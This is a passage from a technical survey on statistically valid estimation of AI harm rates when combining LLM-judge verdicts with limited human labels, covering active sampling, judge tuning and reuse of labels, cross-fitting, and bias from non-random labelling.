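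Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, found this problem with GPT-4o, which had labelled texts for political bias, politeness and misinformation and stated its confidence in each answer. Choosing texts for human labelling in proportion to GPT-4o's stated doubt often produced wide intervals. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, measured how much such choices can help or hurt, using 19 question-answering systems with 1,000 answers each. Humans had already judged whether the cited evidence supported each answer. For each system, they sorted the answers into ten bins by an automatic score and distributed 250 labels among the bins. Giving more labels to bins where the scores implied more uncertainty reduced the mean squared error for 13 of the 19 systems, compared with allocating labels in proportion to bin size.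 The effect ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the top bin's scores were close to 1, so it received 5 labels instead of 25, but humans had accepted only 77% of its answers.

Several methods limit how much a poor judge can increase the variance. Zrnic and Candès mix the active labelling probabilities with a uniform one. With an equal mix, every response has at least half the uniform probability of being labelled, so even a badly overconfident judge can at most about double the variance of uniform labelling. Li and colleagues use early labels to estimate where the judge errs and choose the mix accordingly, moving towards uniform labelling when those estimates are poor. In their experiments, this was essentially never worse than uniform labelling. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with a simpler method, which is to bin the responses by score, label the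 same fraction of each bin, and average the human labels with each bin weighted by its size. On their data about human preferences between chatbot replies, ignoring the scores gave a mean squared error 7% to 62% higher than this method did.

Evaluators can also change the sampling probabilities as labels come in. Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, treat the population as fixed and the sampling as the only source of randomness. At each step they choose the next response at random, with probabilities that may depend on earlier labels but not later ones, and that never fall below a fixed fraction of the probability under uniform sampling. They prove that their estimator is unbiased for any number of labels. But the formula has to account for the changing probabilities. Liu and colleagues used a pilot sample to decide where the remaining labels should go, then pooled all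 the labels and applied the ordinary interval. Their nominal 95% intervals covered the true value only 88.1% to 93.5% of the time.

### Coverage in simulations

*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Merad, Martinon and Raki, 2026) introduces GLIDE, an open-source Python library for these estimators, and tests whether its intervals achieve their stated coverage. In one simulation, the true rate is 55% and the judge's average is 50%. Each run has 500 responses with human labels and 1,000 with only the judge's verdict. Merad and colleagues ran the simulation 1,000 times at each of nine correlations between judge and human, from 0.1 to 0.9. GLIDE's 90% intervals, built by resampling the data instead of using the Wald formula, achieved their stated coverage at every correlation. Intervals from the judge alone almost never contained the true rate. A higher correlation only made GLIDE's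 intervals narrower. At 0.9, they were 33% narrower than intervals from human labels alone.

GLIDE's *Scientific Validity of ASI for Mean Estimation* repeats the test for active labelling with Wald intervals. It keeps the same true rate and judge's average, but the evaluator labels about 200 of 4,400 responses. Coverage again stayed close to the 90% target at all nine correlations. The labelling probabilities followed the judge's true expected error on each response, which can be known in a simulation but not in a real evaluation. The test therefore supports the validity of the intervals, but the savings it reports are optimistic.

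GLIDE departs slightly from the theory because it stops labelling when the label budget runs out, which gives the remaining responses zero probability of being labelled. In the example run this affected 5 of the 4,400 responses, too few to move the estimate by more than about 0.1 points. GLIDE also shuffles the responses first, so the cut-off does not always fall on the end of the original list.

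Merad and colleagues also used real data, the 568 conversations of R-Judge, a benchmark of risky behaviour by AI assistants. Experts had labelled 52.5% of the conversations risky, while a language model acting as judge flagged 65.5%. In each of 1,000 runs, Merad and colleagues gave the estimator only 100 of the expert labels. Coverage matched the stated level for random, stratified and active labelling, despite the judge's 13-point bias. Using the judge made the 90% intervals 16% to 20% narrower than using the expert labels alone, and stratifying by type of application did slightly better than active labelling. All these tests have rates near one half, so they are weak evidence about coverage when harms are rare.

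### What an outside checker must see

The guarantee depends on things the evaluator did, and a published percentage with its margin shows none of them. An outside checker needs four records:

- The population list, completed before the draw, with every response, its prediction and its labelling probability.
- The random draw, with the code and the random seed, so that the checker can rerun it and get the same sample. Ideally an outsider supplies the seed after the evaluator has filed the list, because an evaluator who can try many seeds can pick a convenient sample.
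- The judge as it stood before the draw, including the model version, the prompt and any threshold.
- A human label for every response drawn, given under the stated rule by someone who had not seen the judge's verdict.

Freezing the judge matters because providers update language models without notice. Mozer warns that if one version grades the labelled responses and a later version grades the rest, the measured errors no longer apply. Changing the prompt can cause the same problem. GPT-4o, one of the judges that Wan and colleagues tested, matched the human rate of 4.6% when it scored responses without criteria for harm, but gave 6.3% when the prompt included criteria. If an evaluator measured the residuals with the first prompt and graded the population with the second, the correction would average zero and the estimate would centre on 6.3%.

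The population list shows which responses could never be drawn. If π_i is zero, no human corrects f_i, and the judge's error on that response stays in the estimate. This happens when a team sends only flagged responses to human reviewers. The HarmBench classifier flagged 33 of the 1,040 responses, 27 of them correctly, and missed 21 harmful ones. Reviewing all 33 would remove the false alarms and leave an estimate of 2.6%, little more than half the true rate. If some responses are off limits, for privacy reasons for example, the evaluator can exclude them from the population and report a rate for the rest.

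The guarantee also covers only the rate the correction was built for. Suppose an evaluator labels a random sample of the responses from both Llama models and applies the same pooled correction to each model's rate. With the HarmBench classifier, the estimates would centre on 5.9% for Llama-2 and 3.4% for Llama-3, while the human rates are 4.2% and 5.0%. The pooled correction is correct on average for the two models combined, but it ranks them in the wrong order, and more labels would not fix this. Mozer describes the same problem in comparisons between treatment groups and recommends a separate correction for each group.

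Skipped items are easy to overlook, but they can bias the estimate and make its confidence interval too narrow. Suppose the evaluator uses Llama Guard 3 and draws 200 of the 1,040 responses at random, but the annotators skip ambiguous responses, and 10 of the judge's 20 false alarms are ambiguous. A typical sample contains about two of these ten. If the evaluator drops them and averages the rest, the estimate centres on 5.6% instead of 4.6%. The standard error also falls from 0.94 to 0.72 points, because the dropped responses all had large residuals. The nominal 95% interval then covers the true rate only about 73% of the time.

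The best remedy is to get the missing labels, from a second annotator if necessary. If that isn't possible, the evaluator can compute the interval twice, counting all skipped responses as harmless the first time and as harmful the second, and report the lowest and highest limits. With two skipped responses out of 200, the two estimates differ by one percentage point.

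## Judges and weights tuned on the same labels

The proof that random labelling removes the bias caused by the judge's errors assumes that the evaluator fixed the judge's predictions before drawing the sample. Human labels are expensive, so evaluators often break this assumption by using the same labels to train the judge, rewrite its prompt or choose a threshold, and then to measure its remaining errors. The judge then tends to do better on the labelled responses than on the rest, which makes the correction unreliable and the interval too narrow. *MEC* (2026), a paper on combining predictions with a few labels, calls this "double-dipping".

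Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) measured this effect incidentally in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* They used DeepSeek V4 Pro to grade how faithfully generated sentences matched their source data, and repeatedly revised its prompt to match 540 human labels. Its agreement with humans, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.555 on those labels but 0.350 on 108 new ones. Kimi K3, which used the final prompt but was not used in the tuning, scored 0.712 on the original labels and 0.711 on the new ones. Some of DeepSeek's drop may be due to chance because the new set is small, but no other judge's score fell by more than about 0.02.

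### A judge that has memorised the labels

In the extreme case, the judge reproduces every label it was tuned on. Every residual is then zero, and the estimate is just the average of the judge's predictions, as *Design-Based Inference with AI Predictions* (Chernozhukov, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out.

In the earlier example, a judge flagged 6% of 10,000 unlabelled responses, and 200 human labels lowered the estimate to 4.5%, with an interval from 2.3% to 6.7%. Suppose the evaluator first fine-tunes the judge on those 200 labels until it gets them all right, while its verdicts on the other 10,000 stay the same. The average residual is then 0, so the estimate returns to 6%. The residual variance is also 0, which leaves only the judge's term in the standard error, √(0.0564/10,000) = 0.24 percentage points, and the interval runs from 5.5% to 6.5%. If the true rate is 4.5%, the bias is more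 than six standard errors and the interval almost never contains the truth. Pasting the labelled responses into the judge's prompt as examples can cause the same problem without any training.

Choosing among prompts causes a similar problem. Suppose an evaluator tries ten prompts on 200 labelled responses and keeps the one with the fewest mistakes. Each prompt never misses a harmful response and raises false alarms on 2% of responses, independently of the others. A prompt fixed in advance would average 4 mistakes on the sample, but the best of ten averages only 1.3. The correction therefore averages 0.65 percentage points when it should be 2, so the estimate is about 1.35 points too high on average. With a very large unlabelled set, the nominal 95% interval covers the true rate 39% of the time, compared with 91% for a prompt fixed in advance. Real prompts for the same model tend to make the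 same mistakes, which weakens the effect.

### Training on some labels and correcting with others

The simplest remedy is to split the labels at random, tune the judge on one part and compute the correction from the other. Given the tuned judge, the remaining labels are a fresh random sample, so everything in the previous section applies. However, this leaves fewer labels for the correction.

Ye, Zhao and Wang (2025), in *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify*, study how to divide labels between training the judge and correcting its estimate. If s of the n labels are used for training, the variance of the correction is the residual variance after training divided by n − s. If the residual variance fell in proportion to s^(−1/4), the best split would use a fifth of the labels for training. The best share is smaller if training cannot remove part of the residual variance. Ye and colleagues estimate the actual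 curve from the data. They also recommend training the judge to minimise the variance of its errors instead of the usual mean squared error, because the correction removes any constant error. In their experiments on predicting wine ratings, this change of objective reduced the variance of the estimate by 22% to 42%, and the whole procedure needed 48% to 54% fewer labels than human ratings alone.

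*Cross-prediction*, which Zrnic and Candès (2023) introduced in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, uses every label for both purposes, but never for the same judge. With 200 labels and ten folds, it works like this:

1. Divide the labels at random into ten folds of 20.
2. Set one fold aside and train a judge on the other 180 labels.
3. Have that judge grade the 20 responses it has not seen, and record the residuals.
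4. Have the same judge grade all the unlabelled responses.
5. Repeat for each fold, which gives ten judges and 200 residuals.
6. Average the ten judges' rates on the unlabelled responses, and add the average of the 200 residuals.

Each judge is trained on neither its held-out responses nor the unlabelled ones, so its expected prediction is the same on both and cancels. Chernozhukov and colleagues prove that the estimate is exactly unbiased whatever algorithm trains the judges, provided the variances are finite, as they always are for verdicts between 0 and 1. If the evaluator sampled whole conversations, all responses from a conversation must be in the same fold.

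The procedure suits automatic training better than hand-written prompts, because a person who has read all 200 labels cannot forget 20 of them before writing the next prompt. A single split is more realistic when people write the prompts.

### Stability between folds

An unbiased estimate still needs a valid standard error, and here cross-prediction requires something extra. The ten judges share most of their training labels, and each label helps to train nine judges and to correct the tenth, so the terms in the average are not independent. Zrnic and Candès handle this with a stability condition. Let f₁ be the judge trained without the first fold, and let f̄ be the average of the judges that would come from repeating the training on many independent sets of labels. With K folds, the condition is that

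√(K × Var(f₁(X) − f̄(X))) → 0

as the number of labels grows, where the variance is taken over new responses X. With a fixed number of folds, any rate of convergence will do.

When labelling is random, the stability condition is about the training procedure, not the judge's errors. Training is unstable if changing a few labels can produce a very different judge. If training always produced a judge that flags only responses containing the word "bomb", the judge would often be wrong, but training would be perfectly stable, so the interval would be valid, though wide.

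Zrnic and Candès concede that stability is difficult to verify for complex models. Evaluators can get some evidence without further labels by comparing the ten judges' verdicts on the unlabelled responses. Wide disagreement suggests instability, but close agreement is only weak evidence of stability because any two of the judges share 160 of their 180 training labels. A single split doesn't require stability, so an evaluator who wants the fewest assumptions may prefer it despite the wasted labels. However, the resulting estimate depends on how the labels are divided. *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* (2025) gives intervals for estimates averaged over many splits, and the averaging reduces that dependence.

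Zrnic and Candès tested cross-prediction on deforestation in the Amazon, using satellite images and between 319 and 957 field labels. Its intervals kept their 90% coverage and were narrower than those from either a single split or the field labels alone. When they trained one model on all the labels and corrected it with the same labels, coverage fell below 90%, though the shortfall shrank as labels were added. Coverage fell much further when they dropped the correction. However, in a simulation with 100 labels and features unrelated to the outcome, the endpoints of the cross-prediction intervals varied about 27% more than the endpoints of intervals from the labels alone.

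Chernozhukov and colleagues tested cross-fitting on a trial that gave some low-income adults $1,000 a month and others $50. Claude Opus 4.6 predicted each participant's outcomes, and the researchers used the true outcomes of about 10% of participants to train and correct models built on those predictions. Across 14 outcomes, the 95% intervals covered the full-sample result 94.7% of the time on average. Using the trained models reduced the variance by 27.6% relative to using labels alone, compared with 19.6% for the raw predictions.

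They also give sufficient conditions for reuse without folds to be safe. One is that the judge comes from a class that is simple relative to the number of labels. Another is a stricter form of stability, which rules out judges that memorise labels. Under this condition, replacing one labelled response may change the judge's predictions only by an amount that shrinks faster than 1/√n, even on the response that was replaced.

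A single threshold on a fixed score is about as simple as a class of judges can be. *ObjexMT* (2025), a benchmark on identifying the hidden goal of jailbreak conversations, chose its judge's threshold by trying values on 300 human labels and reported the judge's accuracy on those same labels. Because only one number was tuned on 300 labels, that accuracy is probably only slightly too high. For a fine-tuned language model, or a prompt that somebody rewrites after reading each mistake, nobody can say how large the class is, so separate labels are the only safe choice.

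### Tuning the judge's weight

Power tuning, which gives the judge a weight λ estimated from the labels, is a milder case of reuse because it learns only one number. The guarantee that Angelopoulos and colleagues give for it holds only as the number of labels grows, and Mani and colleagues worked out what happens with a finite number. They analysed a cross-fitted version in which each half of the labels supplies the weight for the other half. For an unlimited supply of unlabelled responses, its exact variance is the sum of four terms:

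- σ_Y²/n, the variance with human labels alone
- −Cov(Y, f)²/(n σ_f²), the gain from using the judge
- a loss equal to the expected squared error in the estimated covariance, divided by n σ_f²
- a further loss because the two halves supply each other's weights

The gain shrinks like 1/n and the losses like 1/n², so the losses matter only when there are few labels. If labels and predictions follow a joint normal distribution, tuning on all the labels beats using human labels alone only when the correlation between judge and human exceeds 1/√(n − 2). With cross-fitting, the threshold rises to 1/√(n/2 − 2).

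| Human labels | Correlation needed, all labels reused | Correlation needed, cross-fitted |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 200 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

Most usable judges pass easily. GPT-5.2, whose predictions of people's chatbot preferences correlated at 0.18 with their actual choices, would fail with 20 labels. With 50, it would pass only without cross-fitting. Even with a completely uninformative judge, cross-fitted tuning multiplies the variance by only 1 + 2/(n − 2), an increase of 11% with 20 labels and 1% with 200.

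The thresholds that assume normal distributions are far too low for rare harms, though. Wan and colleagues labelled a set of responses that Llama Guard 3 also judged. In a large population with the same rates of harm, misses and false alarms, the judge's correlation with human labels is 0.80, so the normal formula requires only 8 labels with cross-fitting. Mani and colleagues' exact formula requires 67. A half-sample of 100 labels contains fewer than five harmful responses on average, and the weight estimated from it has a standard deviation of 0.31 around its best value of 0.69. At 200 labels, tuning beats using human labels alone but does worse than giving the judge full weight. Tuning needs about 330 labels to do better than full weight.

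### Tuning without splitting

Reusing all the labels to set the weight often gives a more accurate estimate than cross-fitting, but a less trustworthy interval. Mani and colleagues prove that the estimate is biased. For a yes-or-no judge that flags a share g of responses, their formula simplifies to

bias = −λ* × (1 − 2g)/n

where λ* is the best weight. When harms are rare and the judge is informative, this is negative, so the estimate understates the harm rate. The reason is that a sample with unusually many flagged responses tends to produce both a downward correction and a larger weight on it. In the Llama Guard 3 example the bias is −0.3 points at 200 labels, about a third of the standard error, and −1.2 points at 50.

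The usual standard error is also too small. If the evaluator treats the estimated weight as if it had been fixed in advance, the estimated variance is

(estimated σ_Y² − estimated Cov(Y, f)²/σ_f²)/n

This subtracts a square from the variance for human labels alone, so the interval is never wider than the one without the judge, even if the judge's verdicts are random. A narrower interval is therefore not evidence that the judge helped.

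Mani and colleagues checked this by drawing 50,000 small samples from protein data, using AlphaFold predictions that had a correlation of 0.81 with the true labels. At 20 labels, the intervals from tuning without splitting contained the true value 87% of the time, less often than those from cross-fitting or from labels alone. When they added noise that lowered the correlation to 0.48, the cross-fitted intervals widened enough to match the coverage of labels alone, but those without splitting still fell short. The estimates were more accurate than those from labels alone with 20 or more labels when cross-fitted, and with 10 or more when tuned without splitting. On the galaxy images, these thresholds were 12 and 6 labels.

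Evaluators can often avoid estimating a weight from the current labels. They can reuse one from an earlier evaluation, which keeps the estimate unbiased even if the weight is no longer the best one. With a yes-or-no judge, they can also use the binning method that Liu and colleagues recommend, which estimates separate harm rates for flagged and passed responses. This method is unbiased as long as the labelled sample contains both kinds of response. The table compares the options for Llama Guard 3 with 200 labels from the large population.

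| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1.48 points |
| Judge at full weight | 1.05 points |
| Weight tuned with cross-fitting | 1.13 points |
| Separate rates for flagged and passed responses | about 0.93 points |

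## Labels chosen in unknown ways: where the judge's errors return

The methods so far require labelling probabilities that the evaluator has set or can look up, but often no such probabilities are available. Reviewers on a safety team may open whichever conversations catch their attention, users may press a "report" button, and annotators may skip items or drop out. In DICES, a collection of human safety ratings of chatbot conversations, 19 of the 123 raters were removed for failing attention checks, as Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) note in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*. Sometimes the only labels available are for an earlier model's responses or for a different set of prompts.

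The evaluator still has to put a labeling probability into the formula. The usual choice is the number of labels divided by the number of responses, which treats the labeled responses as a uniform random sample. If they were chosen some other way, the judge's errors can bias the estimate again.

### The bias as a product of two errors

Two responses are of the same kind if all their recorded features match. For each kind, let b be the true probability that a human would call a response harmful, f the judge's prediction, π the true probability that a response is labelled, and q the labelling probability that the evaluator assumes. We assume for now that, within a kind, harmful and harmless responses are equally likely to receive a human label, a condition statisticians call *missing at random*.

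The general estimator averages f + L × (Y − f)/q over all responses, where L is 1 if a human labelled the response and 0 if not. Over repeated labelling, L averages π and Y averages b, so each term has expected value f + (π/q)(b − f). The target is b. Subtracting it leaves

bias = average over all responses of (b − f) × (π/q − 1)

The factor b − f is the judge's error function, and π/q − 1 is the *weighting error*. The weighting error equals 1 for a kind of response that humans label twice as often as the evaluator assumes. The bias is zero if either factor is zero everywhere. Random labelling with known probabilities removes the weighting error, so the judge could be arbitrarily bad in the earlier sections. If the judge's predictions are right on average for every kind of response, the assumed probabilities can be badly wrong without causing any bias.

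When q is the overall share of responses with labels, the weighting error averages zero across the population, so the bias equals the covariance between b − f and π, divided by q. A judge that scores every response two points too high therefore causes no bias, however uneven the labelling. Bias arises when the labels are concentrated on responses where the judge errs more, or less, than usual. A conscientious reviewer who labels more of the responses where the judge seems unreliable produces this pattern.

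### An example with long and short conversations

Suppose an evaluator has 100,000 conversations, and the judge gives each one a probability of harm. These probabilities are too low for long conversations and right on average for short ones. Reviewers find long conversations more interesting and label them ten times as often as short ones.

| | Long | Short | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |
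| True harm rate | 10% | 1% | 1.9% |
| Judge's prediction | 4% | 1% | 1.3% |
| Human labels | 500 | 450 | 950 |
| Share labelled | 5% | 0.5% | 0.95% |

The evaluator knows only that humans labelled 950 conversations, and assumes every conversation had the same 0.95% chance of being labelled. The average residual should be about 6 points in the 500 long conversations and 0 in the 450 short ones, or 3.16 points over all 950. Adding this to the judge's 1.3% gives an estimate of 4.46%, more than twice the true rate of 1.9%. Long conversations are a tenth of the population, so the product formula gives the same bias, 0.1 × 6 points × (5/0.95 − 1) = 2.56 points.

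The standard error is about 0.75 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from 3.0% to 5.9% and excludes the true rate. Over repeated sampling, intervals built this way would contain the true rate only about 7% of the time, and almost never if the evaluator used four times as many labels. The evaluator would have done better to publish the judge's own figure, which is off by only 0.6 points.

Correct weights fix the estimate. Each labelled long conversation should count 20 times (1/0.05) and each labelled short one 200 times (1/0.005). The correction is then (500 × 20 × 6 points)/100,000 = 0.6 points, and the estimate centres on 1.9%, with a standard error of about 0.44 points. A better judge that predicted 10% for long conversations would also centre the estimate on 1.9%, even with the uniform weights.

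Halving both the judge's error on long conversations and the error in their weighting would cut the bias to a quarter, or 0.64 points, because the two errors multiply. Learning both functions from data is therefore attractive, since neither has to be perfect.

### Rate double robustness

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the average of a product by the sizes of its factors, turns this idea into a bound:

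|bias| ≤ √(average of (b − f)²) × √(average of (π/q − 1)²)

In the example, the two square roots are 1.90 points and 1.42, so the bound is 2.70 points, slightly above the actual bias of 2.56. The bound can be far too large in other cases because it doesn't account for errors that cancel. If the judge had predicted 4% for half of the long conversations and 16% for the other half, with a true rate of 10% in both, the bias would be zero but the bound would still be 2.70 points.

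For a Wald interval to be valid, the bias must become negligible compared with the standard error, which shrinks like 1/√n. Liu, Mukherjee and Robins (2023), in *Assumption-lean falsification tests of rate double-robustness of double-machine-learning estimators*, describe how analysts usually argue that it does. Suppose the error in the learned harm probabilities shrinks like n^(−κ_b) and the error in the learned weights like n^(−κ_p). The bound then shrinks faster than the standard error if

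κ_b + κ_p > 1/2

This is *rate double robustness*. It holds, for example, if both errors shrink slightly faster than n^(−1/4), a much slower rate than the 1/√n of a simple average. "Double machine learning" estimators learn both functions by machine learning, usually with cross-fitting, and combine them in this way.

An off-the-shelf judge does not meet the condition, because its errors stay the same however many labels the evaluator collects, so κ_b is zero. Even a simple, correct model of the labelling probabilities estimates them only at the rate n^(−1/2), which is not fast enough when κ_b is zero. The evaluator can instead train a new predictor on the labels, with the judge's verdict as an input. Or the evaluator can keep the judge, assume a simple model for the labelling probabilities, and include the uncertainty in that model in the standard error.

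No algorithm learns every possible function at a guaranteed rate, so an analyst who trains a new predictor has to assume that the harm probability and the labelling probability are simple in some way. This complexity assumption might be sparsity, meaning that only a few recorded features matter, or smoothness, meaning that similar conversations have similar values. For a function of d features with s derivatives, the best rate that smoothness alone can guarantee is n^(−s/(2s + d)).

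Guerdan and colleagues summarise each exchange in 15 numbers computed from its text. For a function of 15 features with two derivatives, the exponent is 2/19, or about 0.11, so halving the error takes roughly 700 times as many labels. For two such functions, κ_b + κ_p is about 0.21. If both functions are equally smooth, each needs more than 7.5 derivatives to satisfy the condition. Human verdicts seem unlikely to be this smooth, because adding one sentence with a working synthesis route can turn a harmless answer into a harmful one while leaving most of the text unchanged.

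Liu, Mukherjee and Robins point out that many applied analysts never state such assumptions. They publish the interval and cite a general theorem about double machine learning, so the reader has to work out what must be true of the two functions.

### Selection on a few recorded categories

Complexity assumptions are unnecessary when selection depends only on a few categories that the evaluator has recorded. For example, teams commonly review flagged responses more often than passed ones. The evaluator then has only two labelling probabilities to estimate, and can do so by counting the fraction of each group that was labelled.

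Llama Guard 3 flagged 65 of Wan and colleagues' 1,040 responses. Of those, 45 were harmful, as were 3 of the 975 it passed. Suppose a team has labels for 50 of the flagged responses and 150 of the passed ones, and that within each group, which responses were labelled was unrelated to harm. Pooling the 200 labels as a uniform sample gives an average residual of −7.5 points, because false alarms are heavily overrepresented. Adding that to the judge's flag rate of 6.25% gives an estimate centred on −1.2%, an impossible harm rate.

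Stratifying, the binning method described earlier, fixes this. If we estimate the harm rate separately for flagged and passed responses, the overall estimate centres on the true 4.6% whatever errors the judge makes, provided both groups have labels.

The assumption about choice within groups is easy to break. A reviewer who skims the flagged responses and labels the most alarming ones is choosing by more than the judge's verdict. Recording more categories makes the assumption more believable but leaves fewer labels in each group. Anthropic's test of single harmful requests covers 16 policy areas and seven languages, which makes 224 groups when each combination is split by a yes-or-no verdict. With 950 labels, the average group would have about four, and many would have none. The evaluator then has to use information from similar groups, which requires the complexity assumptions again.

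### Extending PPI to labels that are not random

Basic PPI uses the same labelling probability for every item, so it lacks double robustness when labelling depends on recorded features (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026, *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*). Several groups have extended PPI by replacing that single probability with estimated or known probabilities.

*Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (Zou, Witten and Williamson, 2026) gives estimators for three rates an evaluator might want. A social media company that labels comments mainly from accounts with many followers might want the share of problematic comments on the whole platform, among the comments it didn't label, or among those it did. In the conversation example, these rates are 1.9%, 1.86% and 5.7%. All three estimators allow the judge to be arbitrarily bad,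 but they need labels that are missing at random and labelling probabilities bounded away from 0 and 1. The evaluator must also either know those probabilities or assume a structure that makes them easy to estimate, such as a correct parametric model.

*Semiparametric semi-supervised learning for general targets under distribution shift and decaying overlap* (Testa, Xu and colleagues, 2025) allows more flexible models of the labelling probabilities and lets the labelled share fall towards zero as the amount of unlabelled data grows. *Double Robust Semi-Supervised Inference for the Mean* (Zhang, Chakrabortty and Bradic, 2021) had already done this for averages. This requires the product condition, which says that the two learned functions must together be accurate enough. Testa and colleagues warn that if only one function is correct, the estimate may still approach the truth, but a valid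 interval typically requires the correct function to belong to a simple parametric family.

Uneven labelling also reduces precision. The effective sample size, which governs how fast the estimate converges, is the total number of responses divided by the average of 1/π, where π is a response's probability of being labelled. In the conversation example, this is 100,000/182, so the 950 labels count as about 549.

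Features can be missing as well as labels. *A Unified Framework for Inference with General Missingness Patterns and Machine Learning* (Chen, McCormick and colleagues, 2025) handles any combination of missing values, assuming that which values are missing depends only on those recorded and that every pattern of missing values has a probability above zero.

### Labels from other prompts or another model

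Sometimes the evaluator has labels for one population and wants the harm rate in another. If the new population has more long conversations, weighting the long ones more can correct for that. This works only if each kind of conversation is as likely to be harmful in the new population as in the old, an assumption Guerdan and colleagues call "no concept drift". Their estimator adjusts for differences between the populations and for raters who drop out, and also requires the product condition. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) combines the two corrections under the similar assumption that selection depends only on recorded features.

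Guerdan and colleagues tested their estimator on 300 DICES conversations with 25 human ratings each. The labelled conversations mostly involved a single type of harm, while the target conversations involved several. They varied the size of this difference, the dropout rate and the quality of the judge. On average, nominal 95% intervals covered the true mean rating 1% of the time with PPI++ and 40% of the time with RePPI, a version of PPI that first recalibrates the judge.

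The doubly robust estimator reached 32% when it learned the population difference and the dropout probability separately and divided one by the other, and 86% when it learned the combined weight directly. Small errors in the denominator can produce huge weights, which probably explains much of the gap between the two versions. The better version still fell short of 95% in an experiment that the method's developers designed.

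A new model is a harder case than new prompts. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) explains that a correction can fail even on identical prompts, because a new model may write in a different style or at greater length, and the judge's bias may depend on both. The HarmBench classifier, for example, was almost unbiased on Llama-2 but far too lenient on Llama-3. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that reusing a judge's error rates across models has the same problem.

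Using the full text of the response as the recorded feature helps in principle, because a human applying the same rule should give the same text the same label, whichever model wrote it. But the new model may write responses unlike any the old one produced, and reweighting old labels cannot correct for those. *Causal Judge Evaluation* instead uses some new human labels to check whether the average residual on the new model's responses is zero. If those labels were a random sample, they could also be used to compute a new correction.

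With no labels from the new population, the estimate depends entirely on the judge. *Prediction-Powered Causal Inferences* (Cadei, Demirel and colleagues, 2025) studies this situation for experiments whose outcomes nobody has annotated. It shows that conditional calibration, which means that the predictions are right on average for every kind of case, is sufficient. In the product formula, this makes b − f zero everywhere.

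An evaluator who doubts that the harm probabilities carry over exactly from one population to the other can allow for a limited change. The *marginal sensitivity model*, as given in *SLOPE and Designing Robust Studies for Generalization* (2025), assumes that the distribution of outcomes within each kind of case differs between the two populations by at most a chosen factor. With a factor of 2, the estimate of 1.9% in the conversation example becomes a range from 0.95% to 3.8%, before accounting for sampling error.

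### Selection on facts nobody recorded

Weighting fails when selection depends on something relevant to harm that is missing from the records. User reports are an example, because people report a conversation after seeing what the model did. Suppose the evaluator in the conversation example knows the overall labelling rates for long and short conversations, but within each group a harmful conversation is twice as likely to be labelled as a harmless one. The harm rates among labelled conversations would then be 18.2% for long ones and 2.0% for short ones. Weighting correctly by length would give an overall estimate of 3.6%, nearly double the true rate, and the evaluator couldn't detect the error from the recorded data.

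Song and colleagues showed this with housing prices, making homes above a price cutoff 2, 5 or 10 times as likely to enter the labelled sample. They compared an analysis of the labels alone with five versions of PPI. All six analyses were biased, and the bias generally grew as the selection got stronger. They advise researchers to justify their assumptions about labelling with study design and outside knowledge rather than statistical tests.

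Without any assumption about how the labelled conversations were selected, the data support only *worst-case bounds*. The lower bound counts every unlabelled conversation as harmless and the upper bound counts every one as harmful, so the gap between them equals the unlabelled share. If about 100 of the 950 labelled conversations are harmful, the harm rate for all 100,000 lies between 0.1% and 99.1%.

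The range narrows if the evaluator assumes a limit on the selection. Suppose harmful and harmless conversations of similar length differ in their chance of being labelled by at most a factor of 2, in either direction. The true odds of harm in each length group are then between half and twice the odds among the labelled conversations, and the overall harm rate is between 1.9% and 6.6%. The true rate in this example is 1.9%, the bottom of the range, because the selection is as strong as the limit allows. Sampling error widens the range. Labelling 500 conversations chosen at random would give an interval of about 1.2 percentage points either side of the estimate, with no assumption about why people report conversations.

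The limit is hard to choose. *Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models* (2026) bounds the bias according to how strongly an unrecorded factor influences both selection and outcome, and compares that influence with the influence of recorded variables. An evaluator could ask how large the bias would be if the missing factor mattered as much as conversation length. The paper acknowledges that the calculation does not establish how plausible any particular answer is.

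### Using the judge to correct for selection

The judge's verdicts can sometimes narrow the bounds. In *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026) assume that selection may depend on the true outcome and on recorded features, but that once these are fixed, it does not depend on the model's score. In a safety evaluation, among responses with the same recorded features, humans would then be equally likely to label a harmful response whether the judge flagged or passed it, and likewise for a harmless one. They call such a score a *weak shadow variable*, and it need not be accurate or unbiased.

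Consider a population ten times the size of Wan and colleagues' data, with 480 harmful responses among 10,400 and the same error rates for Llama Guard 3. Humans label half of the harmful responses and a tenth of the harmless ones, regardless of the verdict. The evaluator sees the following counts:

| | Labelled harmful | Labelled harmless | Unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flagged | 225 | 20 | 405 |
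| Judge passed | 15 | 972 | 8,763 |

Let w₁ be the number of unlabelled harmful responses for each labelled one, and w₀ the same ratio for harmless responses. Under the assumption, these ratios are the same in both rows, so

225 w₁ + 20 w₀ = 405

15 w₁ + 972 w₀ = 8,763

The solution is w₁ = 1 and w₀ = 9. The 240 labelled harmful responses therefore stand for 480, which gives the correct rate of 4.6%. Stratifying by the verdict, the right method when selection depends only on the verdict, would give 7.2% here.

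When there are more outcome levels than the score can distinguish, the equations have many solutions and give a range. In experiments estimating average satisfaction, based on real customer-service dialogues, Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong found that language-model scores made the range about 89% narrower than the worst-case bounds. Their method also lets the evaluator relax the assumption by a chosen amount, which widens the range.

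The assumption is not directly testable, and it would fail if users mostly reported blatant harms that the judge also catches easily. It also fails if the judge's flags determine which responses humans review. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) reports the same problem in credit scoring, where a characteristic that the lender uses to select applicants cannot also be used to correct for that selection. A safety team that sends flagged responses to reviewers can still stratify by the flag, as long as nothing else related to harm affects which responses are reviewed. If reviewers then pick the worst-looking cases from the queue, neither stratifying nor the shadow-variable method is valid.

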